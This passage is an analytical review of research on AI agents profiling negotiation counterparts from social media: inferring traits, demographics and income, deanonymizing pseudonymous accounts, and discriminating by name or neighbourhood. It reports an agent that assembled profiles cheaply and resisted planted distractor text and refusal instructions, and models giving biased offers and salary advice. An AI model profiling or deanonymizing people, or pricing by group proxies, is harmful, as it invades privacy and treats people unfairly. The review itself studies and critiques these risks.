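Mori and Haruno (2020) report the most direct test on social media in *Differential ability of network and natural language information on social media*. They recruited 239 Japanese Twitter users, with an average age of 22, who completed questionnaires containing 52 scales in total, three of which measured prosocial, individualistic and competitive orientation. They collected up to 3,200 of each person's latest tweets and derived four kinds of data from the accounts. They trained a separate model on each kind and tested it on people it had not been trained on.

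| Kind of data | Examples | Result for SVO |
|---|---|---|
| Network | followers, likes, retweets, number of people replied to | no reliable prediction |
| Timing | hours, weekdays and months of activity, gaps between replies | r = 0.22 for the prosocial scale |
| Word statistics | sentence length, share of positive and negative words | no reliable prediction |
| Bag of words | which of 4,585 common words and phrases a person used | no reliable prediction |

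Mori and Haruno also mention in their discussion that individualists are predictable from timing. But they report no correlation for the individualist scale, and the other scales they count as predictable already total 23. Agreeableness isn't among the 23 either, although network data did predict a scale of empathic concern (r = 0.23).

Prosocial users replied quickly and at more regular intervals, and tweeted more between 6 and 9 in the evening. Mori and Haruno suggest that these users may reply promptly for the other person's sake, but have no explanation for the evening tweets. A generous student who works evening shifts may tweet at other hours, and the pattern might not hold among older people with jobs and children.

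If none of the predictions worked, 52 tests at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would still produce between two and three successes by luck, on average. Mori and Haruno therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/52 ≈ 0.001. The prosocial result passes, since a correlation of 0.22 among 239 people has a p-value of roughly 0.0006.

But the researchers tried to predict each scale from four kinds of data, making 208 predictions in all. Dividing by 208 lowers the significance threshold to about 0.00024, which the prosocial result doesn't meet. They also hadn't expected this result. They had expected timing to predict how strongly people respond to rewards and punishments, which it didn't, and words to predict economic preferences such as SVO. The link between timing and SVO might be real, but it needs confirmation in a new group of people.

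Even if the correlation of 0.22 is real, it is weak. It explains about 5% of the variance and would place a buyer on the correct side of the median about 57% of the time. NICT, the Japanese research institute where Mori and Haruno did the work, wrote that correlations of around 0.25 are "not sufficient" for determining an individual's traits precisely.

### Phone records and a very high score

Singh and Agarwal (2016), in *Cooperative Phoneotypes*, report a much more impressive figure, an AUC of 0.945 for their best model at telling "strong" cooperators from "weak" ones. To build it, they logged the calls, text messages and locations of 54 people around an American university for ten weeks, without recording what anyone said or wrote. They computed 20 measures from the logs, such as the number of calls and the ratio of places visited by day to places visited at night.

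The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen strong cooperator a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The sample had 26 strong and 28 weak cooperators, which makes 728 pairs of one strong and one weak cooperator. An AUC of 0.945 means that the model ranked about 688 of these pairs correctly.

Participants answered 20 questions about cooperative values and behaviour, such as whether they would support higher taxes to help the less well-off. The outcome was based on these answers, not on a measure of SVO. Singh and Agarwal split participants into two groups at the median score of 59 out of 100, so two people with nearly identical answers could end up in opposite groups.

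There are also good reasons to doubt that other studies would reproduce the figure. Singh and Agarwal tried five learning algorithms on the same three measures, and the other four had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.82. The algorithm with the highest AUC classified only 74% of people correctly. A different algorithm had the best accuracy, 79.6%, or 43 of 54 people. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 88%, and it doesn't account for selecting the best of five algorithms.

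A bigger problem is that Singh and Agarwal seem to have used all 54 people to choose the three measures before testing the models. They tested each model by leaving one person out, training on the other 53 and predicting the person left out. If so, each person's answers helped to decide which measures the model would use to predict those same answers. Even if the 20 measures had been random numbers, a few would have happened to fit these 54 people, and a model built on them could have looked accurate. To avoid this, the researchers would have had to choose the measures again for each test, without the person left out.

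The patterns are also hard to interpret. People who visited relatively more places by day than at night were less cooperative, but those who made relatively more of their calls by day were more cooperative. Singh and Agarwal did not correct these correlations for multiple tests, and they advised caution until someone had verified the results in larger, more representative samples.

They nevertheless proposed using such predictions to find cooperative partners on sites like Craigslist and Airbnb. The bicycle seller's agent couldn't do this because it has no access to the buyer's call log or location history. A phone company or a widely installed app might be able to. But anyone who can see the buyer's account can see the times of his public posts.

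### Language models have mostly received SVO, not inferred it

There seems to be no published test of whether a large language model can estimate someone's measured SVO from their social media posts. In related work, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gave a language model people's measured SVO to help it predict their play in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or pass and let it grow. As the title indicates, this brought the model's behaviour closer to that of people. An agent might therefore anticipate the buyer's choices better if it knew his SVO, but it would first have to find that out.

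As a modest test, a researcher could hide the SVO categories of the negotiators in the campsite data and have a model predict them from the chats. The model would have to beat 56%, the accuracy it would get by labelling every classified negotiator prosocial. Even if it did, that would be weak evidence that SVO can be inferred from social media, where posts seldom show how someone treats a stranger.

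### Could an agent work it out from personality?

An agent that estimates the buyer's personality, as earlier models do, can't derive his SVO from it accurately, even with perfect personality data. Among 2,707 people who completed questionnaires covering 81 personality traits, the traits together explained only 13.9% of the variance in SVO. More complicated statistical models and combinations of traits did not improve on a simple weighted sum.

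The square root of 0.139 is 0.37, so an agent with the buyer's answers to every questionnaire could predict his SVO with a correlation of about 0.37. That would put him on the correct side of the median about 62% of the time. But the agent has only his posts. Suppose its estimate of the best combination of traits correlates at 0.3 with the questionnaire version, which is about what models achieve for agreeableness. If the posts are informative about SVO only through those traits, the two correlations multiply:

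0.37 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

This explains about 1% of the variance and gives a correct placement 54% of the time.

The Big Five may be a particularly poor starting point. According to *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2014), research has found inconsistent links between agreeableness and prosocial behaviour. Honesty-Humility, a tendency to be sincere, fair and modest, predicted how people divided money much more consistently. It belongs to a six-trait model of personality called HEXACO and has no direct equivalent among the Big Five, which most of the social media models were trained to predict.

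### Donations and other direct evidence

The multiplication assumes that a person's online behaviour reveals nothing about SVO beyond what personality traits do, which may be false. Donating to a stranger's medical fund is a decision about money for oneself and for someone else, much like a question on the Slider Measure. So is giving away a working lamp that could have sold for $20. Records of such decisions might predict SVO better than 81 questionnaire traits do, and the 13.9% figure doesn't rule this out. If the timing of replies really is linked to SVO, it could also help predict SVO directly.

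Limited evidence suggests that generous acts are a poor guide to SVO. Frei and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their first two surveys, in which SVO correlated only weakly with how often people said they did things like give food or money to a homeless person. People may misremember such acts, and how often they do them also depends on their income and on who asks. Transaction records would avoid the memory problem, but a rich person who isn't generous may still donate more than a generous student.

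A marketplace could test this by asking some users to take the Slider Measure and comparing their scores with what they had given away, refunded or donated through the site. The bicycle seller's agent would have less evidence, since it could see only the donations the buyer had chosen to announce.

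## How accurately can demographics and identity be inferred?

An agent can often infer a buyer's age, gender, home town or occupation more accurately than his agreeableness or SVO, because people state such facts outright. A single post about a first day as a nurse reveals the writer's job, but no single post shows that someone is agreeable. These facts also have clear right answers. Researchers can check a predicted age against a date of birth, while they have to check predicted agreeableness or SVO against a noisy questionnaire.

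In a 2013 study, Kosinski and colleagues predicted both demographics and personality from the same Facebook Likes data. Their predictions correlated with users' ages at about 0.75, compared with 0.30 for agreeableness. If the scores follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that the predictions place someone on the correct side of the median 77% of the time for age and 60% for agreeableness. The model correctly identified which of two users was the man and which the woman 93% of the time, and which was African American and which white 95% of the time.

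Likes seldom reveal a trait outright, but a language model can also read what people write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gave language models the comments of several hundred Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, age, occupation and income. GPT-4's best guess matched the human readers' answer about 85% of the time. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) repeats one of that study's examples, in which a commuter complains about waiting for a hook turn, mentions the size "34d" after a shopping trip and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Melbourne is known for hook turns, 34D is a bra size and the series began in 1990, so the writer is probably a middle-aged woman in Melbourne.

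An accuracy figure means little unless we compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested what language models can infer from the text of posts. Claude named the poster's race correctly 79% of the time, the same as always answering "White". It got gender right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more common gender, which closes about a third of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, since (69 − 54)/(100 − 54) ≈ 0.33. Claude beat the baseline by four percentage points on political ideology and did not beat it on six other attributes.

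These results are compatible if models are good at finding facts that people reveal and much worse at guessing the rest. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) measured the two abilities separately on the accounts of 14 participants. The system found 96.6% of the facts in the accounts (recall), and 97.9% of the facts it reported were correct (precision). The only measure of its inferences was the participants' own ratings, which averaged 4.7 out of 5. Such ratings are weaker evidence, because people tend to accept plausible descriptions of themselves.

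### A profile for under three dollars

Chen and colleagues built an agent that searches the public web for facts about a named person. They tested it on 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. The agent started with only each person's full name and employer, and people checked every fact it reported.

| Who did the search | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
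|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile made with Gemini cost less than $3 and contained about seven false facts on average, compared with about 21 in a GPT-4.1 profile. An agent preparing to negotiate has no human checkers to identify the false ones.

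Academics leave an unusually rich public record, so Chen and colleagues also profiled 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, took about six minutes per person and found 68 facts on average, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Chen and colleagues still regard their results as a likely upper limit, because half of their participants were scholars.

One volunteer's profile shows how an agent might estimate wealth. The volunteer had posted from cafés near work, from a second city at weekends and from expensive restaurants in both places. The agent combined these posts to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of disposable income, none of which appeared in any single post. The volunteer confirmed all three.

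The bicycle seller's agent would probably learn more about what the buyer can afford from an income estimate than from any Big Five score, but the estimate wouldn't show what the buyer is willing to pay. Someone who eats out every week may have little left for a bicycle, or may not care much about bicycles.

### Occupation from fifty tweets

*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well each of several models could infer a user's occupation and main interest from 50 of that user's tweets. The test covered 383 users. The table shows how often the models were correct, with a word-counting method from 2011 for comparison.

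| Model | Occupation, 18 broad groups | Occupation, 38 finer groups | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 62% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 56% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 | 36% | 3% | 31% |
| Word counts (2011) | 56% | 32% | 42% |

The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But the task was easier than it would be with ordinary buyers, because every user had a verified account, a written biography and more than 500 followers, and such people often tweet about their work. Davoudi and colleagues also decided the correct answers themselves by reading the biographies and tweets, so if a plumber never mentioned plumbing, they couldn't have known that the model got his job wrong.

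Even a correctly inferred occupational group can be a poor guide to income. The official American classification that Davoudi and colleagues used, for example, puts surgeons and nurses in the same broad group. The agent would need the job title, which it could get from a post that states it but not from general talk about hospitals.

### Finding the right account

All of this assumes the agent is reading about the right person. Chen and colleagues' agent had a full name and an employer, while the bicycle seller's agent may have only "Mike R." and a photograph. If a buyer posts under a pseudonym, the agent would also have to link that account to him before it could use his posts.

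Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can identify the people behind online accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had published a link to their LinkedIn page. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web access to work out who each person was. It identified 226 correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person for 25. In nearly all other cases it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

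Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify than those of people who link to their own LinkedIn pages, because those people aren't trying to hide. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of users, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were right.

People who write more are much easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films into two profiles, then tried to match them. With the method set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it correctly matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

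In a related test, Davoudi and colleagues gave a model 20 tweets by one user and had it judge whether other tweets were by the same person. GPT-4 averaged 0.85 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It scored about 0.94 when the other tweets came from random users, but only about 0.80 when they were on similar topics. The model was therefore recognising subjects as well as style, and recognising subjects would help less in linking the accounts of someone who keeps a separate one for each hobby.

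Matching gets harder when many people have no account to find. Lermen and colleagues express this as

share of matches that are correct = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of people who have an account among the candidates. Of those people, the agent matches a share T to the right account and a share M to the wrong one. Of the people without an account there, it matches a share F to someone else's. As an invented example, suppose T is 0.5, M is 0.02 and F is 0.05. If every buyer has an account among the candidates, 96% of the matches are correct. If only one buyer in ten does, the same method gets 52% of its matches right.

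An agent can avoid most of these errors by answering only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if just one person in 10,000 had a matching profile, their method could keep 90% of its matches correct and still find about 9% of the people who had one. But a seller's agent that required such strong evidence would have no profile for most buyers.

A wrong match is worse than an ordinary error because it makes the entire profile wrong. Suppose another buyer for the bicycle is a student who can pay at most $340, and the agent confuses him with a surgeon of the same name. The surgeon's age, job, house and holidays all fit together, so nothing in the profile looks suspicious. The agent holds out for $375 and the student gives up. The seller would have taken $320, so the mistake prevented a sale that both of them wanted.

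### Gender and ethnicity when people bargain

Gender is fairly easy to infer, but it is a weak predictor of how well someone negotiates. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Stuhlmacher and Walters found that men got slightly better deals than women on average. A larger meta-analysis by Mazei and colleagues in 2015 put the difference at about 0.2 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen man would do better than a randomly chosen woman about 56% of the time. The gap was smaller when negotiators had experience, knew the range of possible prices or bargained for somebody else. Recent experiments by Townsend and colleagues found no difference in economic outcomes between men and women.

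How the other side treats people may matter more. In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent trained testers to car dealerships around Chicago to bargain for new cars using the same script. Over more than 300 paired visits, dealers quoted white men lower prices than they quoted Black testers or white women. The shared script makes it unlikely that differences in how the testers bargained explain the gap. Ayres and Siegelman suspected that dealers were guessing how much each group would be willing to pay, although the data didn't strongly support any single theory.

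A profiling agent would make exactly that guess. If it learned from past car sales that women had paid more, it might quote women higher prices, and their purchases would then seem to confirm the pattern.

### Do language models treat groups differently?

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, ran a test much like the bicycle sale. They told a language model that they wanted to buy a bicycle, car or house from a named person and asked what their first offer should be. They used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and asked each question 100 times per name.

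GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for bicycles and cars when the seller's name sounded Black. It also suggested lower offers to women than to men. Including the make, model and year in the prompt narrowed the gaps but often didn't close them. For houses, extra details created a racial gap, and some answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The other models that Salinas and colleagues tested gave similar results.

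The gaps almost vanished when the question included an estimated market value, such as $500 for a particular bicycle. The model apparently no longer relied on the name once it had a relevant number. A negotiating agent that looks up prices before making an offer may therefore discriminate less than one that relies on the seller's profile.

Newer models' advice still varies with gender. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for. The candidates had identical qualifications, and only names and pronouns indicated their gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

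The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate over, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men. An employer's agent that made the same assumptions might offer a woman remote work instead of a higher salary. If she would rather have the money, both sides may end up with a worse deal. Born and colleagues point out that such assumptions could be accurate on average and still be unfair to a candidate who has said nothing about her preferences.

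Ethnicity and migrant status also affect the salary advice models give. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four older models for salary advice on behalf of people who differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. They compared 400 pairs of groups and found significant differences in 111, whereas chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The gaps grew when they combined characteristics. The advice was significantly higher for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

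In both salary experiments, the models were advising the person concerned, so the results don't show that an employer's agent would offer women less, though a low target can still cost someone money. The direction of the bias can also vary. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, cites an experiment with about 361,000 résumés that found disparities in both directions. To correct for bias, a developer therefore has to test the model and task in question rather than assume that every model favours white men.

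### Discrimination when nobody states the attribute

Deleting gender and ethnicity from a profile doesn't stop an agent from treating groups differently, because other information correlates with those traits. This is known as proxy discrimination. Suppose a city has two equally large neighbourhoods. Group A makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south, and everyone else belongs to group B. An agent that never sees anyone's group asks buyers from the north for $20 more, because past buyers there paid more. On average, members of group A are then asked for 0.8 × $20 = $16 more, compared with 0.2 × $20 = $4 more for group B.

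In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in simulated mortgage decisions. They showed four small language models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications. The applicant's finances were the same in both, but one version gave a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The models were not told the applicant's race.

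Three of the four models rejected applications significantly more often with the original neighbourhood than with the white one. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model's rejection rate was about 55% with the original neighbourhood and 34% with the white one. The fourth model made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave more reasons for rejecting applicants from minority areas. A negotiating agent could likewise quote everyone the same price but explain less helpfully to some people why it won't go lower.

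Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and some anti-bias instructions made the gaps larger. Giving the models more information may work better. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) examined simulated interest rates when the only hint of an applicant's race was the university they had attended. The racial gaps narrowed when the model also received fuller financial data, much as providing a market value removed the gaps in the bicycle offers that Salinas and colleagues studied.

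An agent that can't see a user's stated ethnicity still has most of the information, because a social media footprint contains many proxies for it. Facebook Likes alone were enough to tell which user was African American and which was white in 95% of pairs. A developer could instead withhold the whole footprint. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a test for pricing agents, identifies customers only by number and shows the agent what they chose before and at what price. Past purchases may also correlate with gender or income, but they relate directly to what the customer wants.

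### What can the counterpart do?

Removing names and links from an account isn't enough to keep it anonymous. Lermen and colleagues removed both from the Hacker News profiles, and their agent still identified two thirds of the users.

Rewriting posts can remove subtler clues. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which language models anonymized text while keeping it useful, but they also cite other experiments in which the remaining context still revealed sensitive attributes. How much a post loses when rewritten depends on why someone wrote it. If the Melbourne commuter changes "hook turn" to "slow junction", she hides her city and keeps her complaint. In a discussion about Melbourne's roads, though, the same change would remove the subject of her comment. She would also have to remove *Twin Peaks* to hide her age, which would leave little of the original comment.

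Chen and colleagues tested two ways of blocking a profiling agent, and both failed almost completely. The first, adding text to a personal page to distract the agent or feed it false information, worked in at most 0.23% of attempts. The second was to instruct the language model to refuse privacy-invading tasks. Only GPT-4o ever refused, and it did so for about 7% of the requests at one stage of the process.

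Deletion worked better. Chen and colleagues used the evidence in their profiles to help volunteers request the removal of specific pages, and some publishers took down both the originals and the copies. But the volunteers had to know what was online and who had published it. Three quarters of them discovered information published without their consent.

A buyer could also send his own agent to bargain. *Private Again* (2026), a law paper, argues that such an agent can withhold the buyer's location, purchase history and demographic details, leaving the seller nothing to discriminate on. Nobody seems to have tested this in a real market. In the bicycle sale, the protection would end when the buyer came to collect the bicycle, but by then the two sides would have agreed on a price.

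People who can't hide their identity might still benefit from mentioning a market value early. Salinas and colleagues' results suggest that a seller with a Black-sounding name could get fairer offers from a buyer's agent by including the bicycle's estimated value in the listing. But the researchers put the value in the buyer's question to the model, and an agent may not trust a figure that comes from the seller.

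## Does a trait profile help an agent negotiate?

A profile gives the bicycle seller's agent an estimate of the buyer's traits before the buyer says anything. Once the buyer starts bargaining, his offers are more direct evidence of what he will pay. The profile is useful only if it adds to what the agent can learn from the bargaining.

### Starting from a guess and correcting it

Negotiation researchers call the learning part opponent modelling. The agent assumes the counterpart belongs to one of several types and gives each type a probability. After every offer, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, then picks the reply with the best expected result.

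Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds:

new odds of type A over type B = old odds × (chance that A makes this offer / chance that B makes it)

In an invented example, every buyer is either easygoing or firm. Without a profile, the agent considers the two equally likely, so the odds that a buyer is easygoing are 1. One buyer's polite posts raise the probability that he is easygoing to 60%, or odds of 1.5. That overstates how much the profile reveals, because GPT-4's estimates would put a buyer on the correct side of the median for agreeableness about 60% of the time, and agreeable people aren't always easygoing bargainers.

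The agent has to choose whether to hold out for $375 or $350. The seller would accept $320, so she gains $55 or $30 if the buyer agrees and nothing if he doesn't.

| Price | Seller's gain | Chance that an easygoing buyer agrees | Chance that a firm buyer agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $375 | $55 | 70% | 10% |
| $350 | $30 | 90% | 70% |

If p is the probability that the buyer is easygoing, the expected gains are

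at $375: 55 × (0.7p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 5.5 + 33p

at $350: 30 × (0.9p + 0.7(1 − p)) = 21 + 6p.

With no profile, p is 0.5 and $350 is the better choice, with an expected gain of $24 against $22 for $375. With the profile, p is 0.6 and $375 is better, at $25.30 against $24.60 for $350. The profile changes the agent's first move, but the change is worth only 70 cents on average, even if the 60% is correct.

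The buyer, who opened at $300, now goes up to $305 and then to $310. Say that an easygoing buyer would raise his offer by so little 20% of the time, and a firm buyer 70% of the time. The odds become

1.5 × (0.2/0.7) × (0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.12,

which is a probability of about 11%. An agent with no profile would have reached 8%. Both agents should now come down to $350, so the two small raises have made the profile irrelevant. To keep holding out for $375, the agent would have had to start out about 94% sure that the buyer was easygoing. Social media estimates don't come close to that. Even among buyers in the top tenth of GPT-4's agreeableness estimates, only about 72% would really be above the median.

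This calculation treats the second raise as new evidence. If the buyer always moves in steps of $5 out of habit, the second raise adds little information. But the first raise alone lowers the probability from 60% to 30%, which is enough to change the agent's decision.

A profile is more useful when the agent can't watch the other side bargain. For example, a seller who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer must base it on the starting probability alone.

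### Agents that recognise a bargaining style

Researchers have built agents that infer an opponent's "personality", but here the word means a bargaining style, which the agent infers from moves and messages during the negotiation. These agents don't use social media data or personality questionnaires.

For their 2020 system, Yang and colleagues programmed seven simulated opponents with different rules for changing their price and choosing their words. The cooperative opponent compromised gradually and wrote politely, while the most aggressive one stuck to its price until the end. The system had to work out which opponent it was facing. For each reply it could make, it predicted how that kind of opponent would respond and estimated how good the resulting position would be. It then chose among replies using

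weight of a reply = weight from earlier training × exp(expected value / β).

With β at 0.05, a reply whose expected value was 0.05 higher got about 2.7 times the weight, so the predictions had a strong influence. After six turns by the opponent, the system correctly identified the opponent's type from seven options about 69% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

The table compares its agreement rate with that of a similar system that had the same earlier training but did not predict the opponent's response.

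| Opponent | Without prediction | With inferred type |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 57% | 88% |
| Competitive | 42% | 44% |
| Mix of all seven | 47% | 56% |

The 20% improvement that Yang and colleagues report is a rise of nine percentage points in the agreement rate against mixed opponents. The rate barely changed against the competitive opponent.

Most of the benefit came from closing more deals. Yang and colleagues scored each negotiation by the share of the price range the system won, with a score of zero when the talks failed. With prediction, the average score against mixed opponents rose from 0.38 to 0.47. Dividing these averages by the agreement rates gives about 0.81 per completed deal without prediction and 0.84 with it, so the prices hardly improved.

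It is also unclear how much the inferred type contributed. Yang and colleagues built another version that predicted the opponent's next response without first identifying a type. It reached fewer deals (48%), but its overall reward, which included a penalty for failed talks, was almost the same, at 0.15 compared with 0.16 for the version that inferred a type. The system without prediction scored 0.00. Predicting the next response seems to have mattered more than identifying the opponent's type.

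All of these opponents were programs, and the system had learned their styles from labelled examples. A human buyer has no such label and may switch from polite to stubborn halfway through a negotiation.

*Inferring Personality Types for Better Automated Negotiation* (Pucha and Paruchuri, 2020) used transcripts of people instead. Its four types, individualists, cooperators, competitors and altruists, resemble the categories of social value orientation. Players acted out each type while dividing gold, iron, bananas and spices with a computer negotiator, which produced 30 transcripts per type. The model started with equal probabilities for the four types and updated them based on the player's moves, such as conceding or repeating an offer, and the emotions the player displayed.

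When the model had to choose between two types, it recognised altruists more than 70% of the time. It told individualists from competitors only 50% to 60% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Each pair of types had just 20 test transcripts, and random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. Pucha and Paruchuri labelled the transcripts themselves, and they counted a player who kept agreeing without much bargaining as an altruist. The model may therefore have recognised altruists easily partly because the labels were based on behaviour it could see in the transcripts.

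Pucha and Paruchuri report better results when the agent has the right type for the other negotiator. They calculated those results within their model, using rewards they had assigned to each type, so the results don't show whether the agent would get better deals from real people.

Some newer systems leave personality out. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) returns to the campsite negotiations and tracks a probability for each of the six orders in which a camper might rank food, water and firewood. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, gives the simulated counterparts hidden types that exclude personality traits, though it acknowledges that traits correlate with outcomes in studies of language models. This seems sensible for a negotiator, because a camper's ranking determines which trades will work, while his agreeableness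 only hints at how he might respond to them.

### Language models that know what the other side wants

An agent that infers something about its counterpart must still use that knowledge to make better offers. Researchers can test this ability separately by telling the agent what the other side wants.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents negotiating the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty, and how much each side cared about each term varied randomly. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The table shows average results from 100 negotiations per condition, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

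| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The sellers' average fell from 0.446 to 0.402 when they knew the buyer's priorities, but this drop could be chance, because each average has a standard error of nearly 0.02. The buyers' gain in the same negotiations is too large to dismiss as chance, even though they had received no information.

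The agents had understood the lists. They wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and by the middle of a negotiation the informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's main priorities were more than 70% accurate. But sellers then moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. This is like the bicycle seller's agent discovering that the buyer wanted a helmet and including one for free, when it could have asked for another $15.

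Buyers and sellers often preferred different car models or interiors. The final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on one of these and deals where the buyer did. The first price that either side proposed predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price did.

Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to name a concession and a demand before every offer. The requirement made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

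The information did help the pair as a whole. Their combined result was 1.148 when both agents had lists, up from 1.096 when neither did. This gives some support for using a profile cooperatively, to look for trades that suit both sides.

The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, and a stronger model might bargain better with the same list. Still, a list of true priorities is far more useful than a rough estimate of agreeableness, so an agent that can't benefit from the list is unlikely to benefit from the estimate.

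Other experiments suggest that language models adapt poorly to their situation. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People doing the same task typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at $225,000. The researchers then varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. Some models playing sellers with poor alternatives and little time still opened at $235,000.

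*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with a program that plays the optimal Bayesian strategy against two types of buyer. The models reached agreement in more than 98% of negotiations but took about three rounds, whereas the Bayesian program took one round with one type and about one and a half with the other. With losses from delay subtracted, the models kept about two thirds of the available value, and the program kept at least 93%. A developer could let a separate program do the Bayesian calculation and use the language model only to read and write messages.

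### What a profile would predict about the price

A rough calculation shows how much an estimate of agreeableness could reveal about the price. Let T be the buyer's actual agreeableness, E the agent's estimate and Y the buyer's gain from the bargaining, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Then

E = aT + error in the estimate

Y = bT + everything else that affects the gain.

Here a is the correlation between the estimate and the trait, and b is the correlation between the trait and the gain. If the error in the estimate is unrelated to everything else that affects the gain, the correlation between the estimate and the gain is a × b.

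For agreeableness, a is about 0.3 in the larger social media studies. Barry and Friedman's experiment puts b at −0.07 for buyers, so

0.3 × (−0.07) ≈ −0.02.

Squaring this gives 0.0004, so the estimate would explain about 0.04% of the differences in what buyers gain. In the bicycle sale, a buyer one standard deviation above average in agreeableness would pay about $1 more, while one whose estimated agreeableness was that high would pay about 30 cents more. If the estimate had the accuracy of 0.14 that two language models achieved on Italian Facebook posts, the difference would be 14 cents.

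The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Barry and Friedman had 184 buyers, so the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about −0.21 to 0.08. Even the low end would give a product of only −0.06. The calculation also uses questionnaire scores instead of the trait itself, and noise in those scores lowers both correlations. If the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for the noise would change the product from −0.021 to −0.026.

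Extraversion looks more promising. Models estimate it from social media with a correlation of about 0.4, and its correlation with buyers' gains was −0.26. Multiplying the two suggests that estimated extraversion would have a correlation of about −0.10 with gains, which would explain about 1% of the differences between buyers. In the bicycle sale, a buyer whose estimate was one standard deviation above average would be expected to gain $1.40 less than the average buyer.

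The assumption that the errors are unrelated can fail. For example, a post about a stolen bicycle would reveal the buyer's deadline, and so predict the price better than the formula allows. But the agent could use that deadline without estimating any trait.

### Tailored tactics might do better

The product measures how well an estimate predicts the result when the agent treats every buyer alike, but a profiling agent would treat them differently. If a friendly tone works on agreeable buyers and annoys disagreeable ones, the effects can cancel out in the average, and agreeableness will appear not to matter. The agent could still benefit from choosing the right tone for each buyer.

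An invented example shows how much. Compared with a businesslike tone, a friendly tone raises the price by $5 with buyers above the median in agreeableness and lowers it by $5 with the rest. An agent that is friendly to everyone gains nothing on average. One that knows everyone's agreeableness is friendly only to the agreeable half and gains $2.50 per buyer. If it places buyers on the correct side of the median with probability q, it gains

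2.50 × (2q − 1).

The agent gains 50 cents, a fifth of the possible benefit, when q is 0.6, and 20 cents when q is 0.54, as with the Italian posts. So the product misses something, but a poor estimate also wastes most of the benefit from tailoring.

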